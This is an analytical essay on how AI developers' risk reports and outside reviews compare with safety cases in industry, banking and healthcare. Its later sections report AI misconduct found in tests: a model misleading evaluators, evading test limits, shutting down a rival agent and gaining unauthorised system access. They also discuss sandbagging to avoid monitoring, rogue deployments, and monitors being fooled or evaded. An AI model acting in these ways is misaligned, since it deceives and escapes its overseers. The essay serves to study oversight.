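Published scores could push AI developers to fix weaknesses in the same way. They could also lead developers to neglect what isn't measured, as happened at the eye hospital. For example, developers might neglect failures in long conversations if the published test covers only single requests. Outsiders would find either effect harder to measure than they did in England, which had about 600 NHS organisations and a neighbour without the policy, because only a few companies build the most capable models and they all publish something. Researchers also can't learn whether a model could help a skilled attacker make a weapon by surveying ordinary users, as they can learn about waiting times by surveying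 patients.

### Industrial safety

On July 6, 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry. According to The Press and Journal's *Piper Alpha Cullen report left no stone unturned*, he later recalled that the operator had never systematically identified the platform's hazards. It had relied on shutdown valves and a limited water-spray system, and the first explosion wrecked both.

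The first of Cullen's 106 recommendations, quoted by Thompson and Taylor in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*, was that the operator of each installation should have to submit a safety case to the regulator. His report said a company should carry out this formal assessment mainly "to assure itself that its operations are safe", and only secondarily to demonstrate this to the regulator. Under the rules that followed, however, an operator could not run an installation until the regulator had accepted its safety case.

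Within 15 years, people in the industry were describing these priorities in reverse order. *Exploring the Role and Content of the Safety Case* (Conlin, Brabazon and Lee, 2003) said the "prime purpose" of a safety case was to demonstrate to the regulator that the company had effective means of operating safely. That doesn't prove companies had stopped using safety cases for their own purposes. But a writer who thinks first of the regulator will probably choose different material from one who is looking for faults.

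Nobody has measured the benefits of safety cases well. One paper published by the CSB, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents, explains that the rules exist to prevent disasters, which are rare and hard to define. Disasters that didn't happen are also hard to count. Sujan (2016) cites studies that found little evidence of how well safety cases work as a tool for regulators.

There is much better evidence of how a safety case can fail. On September 2, 2006, leaking fuel met a hot pipe on a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft designed in the 1960s. The aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, examined why a recently completed safety case had not identified the danger.

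BAE Systems, the manufacturer, drew up the Nimrod safety case with a team from the Ministry of Defence. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's summary of the review. The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. In a passage quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, Haddon-Cave wrote that the people involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

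In a 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave (*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*) described the consequences of that assumption. The people who flew and maintained the aircraft had no part in writing the safety case, and very few knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a slide presentation, although it had not properly dealt with 40% of the risks, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. His review concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*.

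Haddon-Cave found similar faults in military safety cases generally. Consultants, some of whom had never seen the equipment, wrote long, repetitive documents that gave customers the answer they wanted. Auditors paid more attention to whether the process had been followed than to whether the argument was right. The inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash, also led by Cullen, had already heard that auditors were following paper trails without finding out what was happening in practice.

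Under guidance from Britain's Ministry of Defence, a safety case should be the basis for managing safety as well as a way to demonstrate it and comply with the law. The Nimrod document did none of these well, so its dual purpose does not fully explain the problem. It also differed from an offshore safety case in that the ministry was assessing its own aircraft, which were already in service and kept flying during the assessment.

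Haddon-Cave still said safety cases were "invaluable" if used properly. He wanted to rename them "risk cases" so that writers would look for danger instead of assuming safety. He also wanted the armed forces to write them in-house, give crews and maintenance staff a major role, and keep them short. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) lists confirmation bias and paperwork exercises among the weaknesses of current practice, so these faults have persisted despite the reforms.

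His advice on length seems to conflict with AI researchers' main complaint, which is that system cards leave out too much about how developers ran the tests. Cullen thought a safety case could outline the methods and point readers to the details. If system cards did the same, a release committee could read a short argument and a specialist could still check a test's settings.

AI developers are more likely than the Nimrod team to have the right people involved, because the staff who test a model often help to write its system card. Developers also have less excuse for assuming that a new model is safe anyway, since it has no 30-year record, though they might be too reassured that the previous model caused no serious harm. An engineer who suspects a fuel leak can inspect the pipe, but nobody can yet reliably predict what a model will do by inspecting its weights, so an AI safety case depends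 much more on tests of behaviour.

### What mattered in each field

| Figures | What depended on them | Who could check them | Would managers have wanted them anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company segments | Investors' opinion of the company | Auditors, who could compare segments with total profits | Yes, since executives already used them |
| German banks' risk estimates | The amount of capital each bank needed | Supervisors, and anyone who could count later defaults | Yes, but not necessarily the same estimates |
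| NHS waiting times | Managers' jobs and freedom from inspection | Occasional auditors, and patients in surveys | Partly, since hospitals needed waiting lists but not the exact targets |
| Nimrod safety case | Formal approval of an aircraft already flying | An independent adviser | Apparently not |

High stakes affected English hospitals and German banks very differently. The hospitals could improve their ratings by treating patients faster or by changing the records, and many did treat patients faster. The banks could reduce their capital requirements by changing their estimates, without making any loans safer. Too little probably depended on the Nimrod safety case, because the aircraft would keep flying unless someone found a reason to stop it. Consequences are therefore most useful when real improvement is the easiest way to avoid them, or when someone is likely to notice if they are avoided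 in any other way.

An independent checker also needs something to compare the figures with. The Nimrod team had an independent adviser and still approved a bad document. The economists who studied German banks had no special authority over them, but they could compare the banks' figures with actual defaults.

AI developers rarely have such data about the dangers that matter most. Suppose a bank forecasts that 1% of its 1,000 loans will default in a year, and the true rate is 2%. It expects 10 defaults and will probably see about 20. If the forecast were right and the loans defaulted independently, the chance of 20 or more defaults would be only about 0.3%, so one year is enough to expose the error. Now suppose a developer estimates a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year, and the true chance is again 2%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be about 90% if the developer were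 right and is about 82% at the true rate, so outsiders would learn almost nothing from such a decade about whether the estimate was right.

More common failures are like loan defaults in that they can be counted. A developer can count how often a released model gives a false report of its work, helps with a harmful request or tries to get round a restriction. The developer could publish a forecast of each rate before release and later publish what its monitoring found. It would be supplying both figures, much as English hospitals report their own waiting times, so someone else would have to check that the monitoring was catching most of the failures.

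## Can one risk report serve both the board and the public?

One risk report can inform both a developer's leaders and the public if the leaders read it before they decide and someone outside the company can compare the published version with the full one. Anthropic's Risk Reports come fairly close to meeting these conditions. The chief executive must approve each report, but the board normally receives it afterward, and outside reviews of the August 2026 report took two to three months to appear. Reviewers have found a miscounted survey answer, evidence too weak for its conclusion, and signs that Anthropic's models may already have crossed a threshold, but they have a much harder time finding out whether a report changed what the company did.

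### The ASL-3 safeguards report

When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it wanted a document that would explain to both its board and the public why it believed the protections met its standard. Karnofsky worked on the resulting ASL-3 safeguards report, which required collecting information from many parts of the company. He thinks this gave Anthropic a much better understanding of its biggest weaknesses and of which safeguards its argument depended on most.

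Karnofsky also says the report affected later decisions. Staff regularly had to decide whether to exempt a customer from the classifiers or change how the classifiers worked. People often pointed out that they would have to explain any change in the next update to the report. He thinks this discouraged changes that increased risk, but did not rule out any particular one.

This is one writer's recollection, and he doesn't name a weakness that the report uncovered or a change that staff dropped because of it. Still, both effects are plausible. A private memo to the board might have uncovered the same weaknesses, since the benefit came from collecting the information. Publication probably contributed more to the reluctance to make changes, because outsiders could compare one version with the next.

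But the prospect of having to explain a change can't deter one that nobody has noticed. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that had lasted eleven months, according to a blog post on security, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). As a result, the company raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons. The classifiers had been in use only since May 2025, so the gap must have been open when Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026.

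### How Anthropic produces a Risk Report

Anthropic made this kind of report routine when it rewrote its policy in 2026. Under version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all the models Anthropic has released and any internal model that could pose significantly greater risks, from misalignment or automated research, than the models in earlier reports. Any model the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research is always included.

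Anthropic's experts draft the risk report. Colleagues then look for gaps and weak methods, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The draft and the criticism go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. After approving the report, they send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, along with their decisions and the internal criticism.

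The chief executive uses the report to make a decision, and the board uses it to oversee a decision already made, unless the report relies so heavily on rivals' risks that the board and trust must approve it.

At least 200 Anthropic employees receive the full report, and all staff with regular clearance receive a version with minimal redactions. Until July 2026, everyone with regular clearance was supposed to get the full report. The public gets another version, in which Anthropic must disclose each redaction and tries to give a brief reason, such as protecting trade secrets or public safety.

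Sharing the full report with 200 people provides a check on the public version, because they can see what is missing from it. Employees can report possible breaches of the policy anonymously. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public.

People who know that most of their report will be published may write more guardedly. They may save their bluntest criticism for the internal feedback, which Anthropic's chief executive, board and trust all see but which the company does not promise to publish. This is a sensible way to give leaders franker advice without producing two different assessments, but the public may not learn how strongly staff disagreed.

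A report can describe Anthropic's models as they were up to 30 days before publication. If the company starts using a new model internally the day after that cut-off and then takes the full six months to publish its next report, the model won't appear in a report for about seven months. The 30-day deadline for analysing a riskier internal model separately would shorten the wait, but the 30 days start when Anthropic determines that the model is riskier, which may be well after employees start using it.

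### When outside review is mandatory

Anthropic must arrange an outside review if a report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version leaves out too much for readers to meaningfully judge the report's conclusions. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request a review of any report.

A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation and in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration. In Anthropic's example, if better methods and more computing power normally produce a 9-fold increase in a year, a doubled pace would produce an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

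Anthropic's own conclusion about the threshold therefore helps determine whether an outsider has to check its findings. If Anthropic wrongly concludes that no model has crossed the threshold, it removes the requirement for an outside review when one would be most useful. The trust could still ask for a review, but it would need some reason to doubt the company's conclusion.

Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and their organisation should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for its income. The trust must approve the choice of reviewers. They see everything except what the company has a legal reason to withhold, and they comment on whether the public redactions were justified. They can publish anything that isn't confidential.

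The timing is less demanding. Anthropic gives reviewers the report within a week of sending it to the board and trust, then asks for comments within 30 days. By then, the chief executive will normally have approved the report. Anthropic says it will try to move towards having the reviewers finish before the board and trust carry out their own review, and may require this later.

### The August 2026 report

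The second report under this policy, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out on August 14. Its 186 pages cover Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model that Anthropic calls "Model 2". The next report is due between mid-November 2026 and mid-February 2027.

The report is strongest where it describes changed practices. Anthropic lists how its policy has changed since February, including new definitions of two thresholds. It also disclosed the classifier gap, which made its earlier assessment look too favourable. An outsider couldn't have found that gap by comparing the published reports, so the disclosure is reasonable evidence that Anthropic will publish some embarrassing facts.

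Anthropic also explained why it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned behaviour. ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* (2026) describes tests in which Mythos 5 misled evaluators about the quality of its work and tried to get round the limits of a test environment. In one test, several agents competed for resources in a shared workspace, and Mythos 5 shut down a rival. The controlled tests were designed to bring out bad behaviour, so they don't show how often it happens in ordinary use. Cybersecurity results also influenced the rating, but Anthropic redacted some of the details.

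The report gives outsiders more information about Anthropic's decisions than a system card would. It covers Model 2, which Anthropic had not released, whereas OpenAI has not listed a card for GPT-6.1 Astra, which it shelved. It also includes a section on how Anthropic reviews models before deploying them internally. Anthropic's policy requires it to explain how it decided to start using models internally between reports, and whether those decisions still look reasonable. The policy does not require the company to name a result that would have changed its decision.

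Anthropic lists four limitations of its misalignment assessment, including that models may recognise tests more often than researchers believe. Kumari (2026) explains in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that a model that recognises a test could deliberately do badly in order to get deployed or face less monitoring. In response, Anthropic keeps some arguments that don't depend on realistic tests, such as evidence from monitoring models in use.

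In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Anthropic concedes several of his objections but leaves its conclusions unchanged. Conceding a minor objection needn't change a conclusion, but readers can judge whether an objection is minor only if Anthropic explains how much weight it gave it.

Claude also reviewed the misalignment assessment, and the report has a section on its comments. Its review might catch mistakes in the reasoning, but a model is hardly an independent judge of a document about whether models like it can be trusted. Anthropic itself warns in its policy that AI systems might manipulate the evidence once they do much of the risk analysis. A critique by named employees would be more useful to outsiders. In 2025, Anthropic published an internal review alongside its pilot report on sabotage, so it could do so again.

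### Risk reports or safety cases?

In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, Greenblatt says he would rather have companies publish risk reports than argue for safety in safety cases. The report writers would collect all the significant evidence about current and near-future danger at a company, including incidents, broken commitments and interviews with employees. They would present the strongest arguments on both sides and wouldn't have to reach a verdict.

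Greenblatt's main objection to safety cases is that researchers who spend weeks arguing that a model is safe may become worse at noticing that it isn't. He thinks the effect is stronger when the company would probably go ahead even without a good safety case, because there will then be pressure to make the company look as good as possible. He admits that researchers writing a risk report could also feel pressure to play down their concerns. Haddon-Cave had a similar aim when he wanted to rename military safety cases "risk cases".

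The usual reply is that the developer should bear the burden of proof, because evidence about powerful models will be sparse and a company can avoid looking for evidence that would make it look bad. If the developer must show that its model is safe, sparse evidence is a reason to stop, whereas it would seem to permit continuing if critics had to show that the model is dangerous.

Greenblatt sets out this reply himself and agrees about the burden of proof. But he expects that emphasising safety cases would mostly produce bad ones, which wouldn't alarm anybody enough to stop the company. Employees might also look less hard for evidence of danger. He would put the safety case inside the risk report, where others could criticise it, and require developers to say when they could no longer make a convincing safety case.

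These are Greenblatt's predictions about how people in AI companies would behave, and he has no data to support them. Much depends on whether anybody can reject a safety case. A commenter on his post said the comparison would look different if someone evaluated the cases and research had to stop when safety was in doubt.

OpenAI's September 2026 proposal to require safety documentation before a training run continues would at least delay a team that couldn't complete it. But the people best placed to write the documentation would often want the run to continue. If they also approved it, the requirement might add only paperwork. A few rejections, with the reasons, would be better evidence that the system worked than a long series of approvals.

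Anthropic uses elements of both approaches. It writes Risk Reports about its own models, but it recommends requiring every frontier developer to make a strong argument for safety, ideally with third parties deciding which arguments are adequate.

The misalignment chapter of Anthropic's August report is also built much like a safety case. Its eight main claims all support the conclusion that the risk is low. For example, Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. The limitations come afterwards. Greenblatt's worry about researchers arguing for safety therefore applies to this chapter too, even though Anthropic was free to report a high risk and did raise its rating.

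### METR's assessment of four companies

An outside organisation can also write the risk report. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and shared private information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose. METR then wrote a public report on all four.

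METR assessed whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company made stopping it a high priority.

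Much of the evidence came from METR's own tests. The researcher who had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring played a misbehaving AI model and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes, as they can read a model's written reasoning.

METR thought monitoring this reasoning was likely to work, partly because the companies said they had not intentionally trained it to look legible. METR ran experiments on how misleading a model's reasoning could be, but it largely had to take the companies' word about the training.

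The companies could not veto the public report, which METR considered a meaningful improvement on some earlier arrangements. But until a company approved the release of its private information, it could leave the pilot without the public finding out. Companies could also redact or anonymise facts about themselves, and METR told readers only when it thought a redaction was highly relevant to its conclusions. Some interesting details that supported METR's main claims were redacted without notice.

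METR also admitted to leaving out some claims that would have made a company look bad, where it could not firmly defend them and they mattered little to its main conclusions. It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It said its work depends on good relationships with them, and that this affected the terms of the pilot and some of its judgements.

Leaving out a claim you can't defend is normal editing. The report would be biased only if METR had been more willing to keep equally weak claims that flattered the companies, and readers have no way to check that. METR accepts no payment for this work, but it needs the companies' cooperation to repeat it. A reader commented that METR needs the relationship more than the companies need the evaluation.

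### What reviewers have found in Anthropic's reports

METR began reviewing Anthropic's own assessments in 2025, starting with the pilot report on sabotage. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft critique by the company's Alignment Stress-Testing Team and sample data from its alignment tests (METR, 2025). It also shared the internal evidence it had used to conclude that Claude Opus 4 was below one of its autonomy thresholds. With this material, METR could judge whether Anthropic's conclusions followed from its evidence, but it had to trust that the evidence was complete and representative. METR wrote that its practices would not have held up against a developer that tried to game the review.

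An honest developer can also fail to provide evidence because it does not know the evidence exists. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. The company disclosed three incidents in July 2026. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January 2026 involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

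METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 in March, five months before anyone at the company noticed this incident, so even a careful review of the documents would not have revealed it. But Anthropic found the incident because it was preparing material for an outsider. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other incident as serious. Karnofsky reported a similar benefit from writing the safeguards report, but here Anthropic specified what it had missed.

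METR's reviews have also led to changes in the reports. METR reviewed two versions of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, dated February 11 and March 3, and expected Anthropic to update the public text to match the second. In May, METR reviewed the section of the February Risk Report on automated research, where Anthropic had called the risk of catastrophe "very low". METR said it would probably have disagreed if it had only the report to rely on. Anthropic had also counted one missing survey answer as a "no". METR expected the company to revise the public version of this report too.

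METR still accepted that the risk was very low, because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests. METR's published summary doesn't show whether Anthropic's leaders had good evidence that they left out of the report, which would be a failure of external reporting, or relied on weak evidence and turned out to be right, which would be a failure of internal judgement.

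Two METR reviews covered parts of the August report. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the misalignment section using only Anthropic's internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers kept their conclusions. In a heading in one of his posts, Mowshowitz summarises METR's view as questioning the methodology while affirming that the risk was low.

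The November review used much more private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models Anthropic had on July 15 might plausibly have crossed the company's "early warning threshold". Mowshowitz quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who went further and said that, on her reading, the company had already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

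Anthropic had revised that threshold on July 8, a week before the date the August report covers. It explained that the earlier wording was unclear about cases where AI sped up research but other factors kept overall progress steady. Under the new wording, such cases don't cross the threshold. This is a reasonable clarification, but the same threshold helps determine when outside review is mandatory. If Cotra is right, Anthropic should now get an outside review of any heavily redacted report on these models, as it had already chosen to do in this case.

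### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to have outside evaluators work inside the companies instead of relying on documents sent to them. Much of what the public has learned from such access still comes from work that began before those pledges.

CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes one pilot, which ran at OpenAI from July 21 to August 11. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied the researchers, who worked on company devices that never left the building. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring.

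OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose whether it had. OpenAI says it has fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. The exercise was therefore much more useful to OpenAI's engineers, who learned what to fix, than to outsiders who wanted to know how well the monitoring worked.

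There are good reasons for giving the public less detail about a security flaw, especially before the company has fixed it. Withholding the fact that a redaction exists is harder to justify, since an attacker learns almost nothing from that. The terms have varied a lot from one review to another:

| Review | What the evaluators saw | What the company could control | What readers could learn about redactions |
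|---|---|---|---|
| METR on four companies, May 2026 | Internal models and private information | Release of its own private information, but not the report as a whole | Only those METR thought highly relevant |
| METR on Anthropic's misalignment section, October 2026 | The internal Risk Report | Publication and every part of the text | That there were none |
| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring, October 2026 | Internal code, documentation and some staff | Sensitive information in a broad summary | Nothing from the evaluators independently |
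| METR on Anthropic's automated research section, November 2026 | The private Risk Report and extensive other data | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether METR's findings depended on it |

The November terms were better for readers than those of the OpenAI pilot, but readers still did not get the evidence. For its related study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, METR said Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk, including an analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress. Readers know the evidence exists and that METR relied on it, but they still have to trust METR's interpretation.

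The pledges have led to new arrangements. Jurkovic and colleagues expect future work with Anthropic to be on different terms after the company's announcement about independent evaluators. OpenAI signed its agreements with four evaluators in November. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second round of risk assessment, from August to October 2026, and proposes how developers could produce and share evidence about internal incidents, monitoring and the pace of AI research.

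Greenblatt would go further and have embedded outsiders write the risk report, ideally with the same access as employees. Reviewers would then no longer depend on a document prepared by the company. But he acknowledges that staff might share less with one another if they knew an outsider would put bad news in a report. Companies also worry that evaluators could take secrets to competitors. If managers respond by keeping sensitive discussions away from the evaluator, the company's own employees may also learn less.

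### Checking figures and checking decisions

An evaluator with good access can check with fairly little work whether published figures match internal ones. Suppose a report contains 500 figures, and an evaluator compares 50 of them, chosen at random, with the original records. If 30 of the 500 were wrong, the chance of finding none of them in the sample would be only about 4%. Finding no errors would therefore be good evidence that at least 94% of the published figures were accurate.

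Checking only what is in the report would not reveal a test that the company left out. To look for omitted tests, the evaluator would have to start with the company's records of the tests it ran and compare them with the report. This requires broader access and works only if the records are complete. Anthropic had trouble finding all the relevant transcripts in its own systems, so an outsider could easily miss some too.

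About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed its policy's main procedures. The policy excludes "substantive outcomes" from this review. The reviewer could confirm that the chief executive received the Risk Report and the internal criticism before approving the report, but that would not show that the figures drove the decision. The report could influence the decision only if he received it beforehand, and even then he might already have made up his mind.

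An embedded evaluator could look for stronger signs that results affect decisions, such as managers postponing a launch or tightening safeguards after a bad result. But an incident or a commercial problem might have been the real cause, as with some of OpenAI's training pauses. The evaluator would learn more by asking leaders, before the results arrived, what they would do for each possible result, then comparing their answers with what they did.

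A report can also be accurate and candid without persuading the people who run the company. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Mowshowitz describes the resignation of David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports OpenAI published with major launches, including the GPT-6 Astra card. Robinson said AI companies weren't nearly careful enough, and that fixing this would require changes in their culture as well as new rules. Mowshowitz reads the Astra card as full of warnings.

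Robinson's statement, as Mowshowitz quotes it, doesn't identify a test result that OpenAI ignored, and the company restricted Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities at launch. Robinson and OpenAI's leaders may have accepted the same figures and disagreed about how much risk was tolerable. If so, an evaluator could have verified every number in the card without discovering the disagreement.
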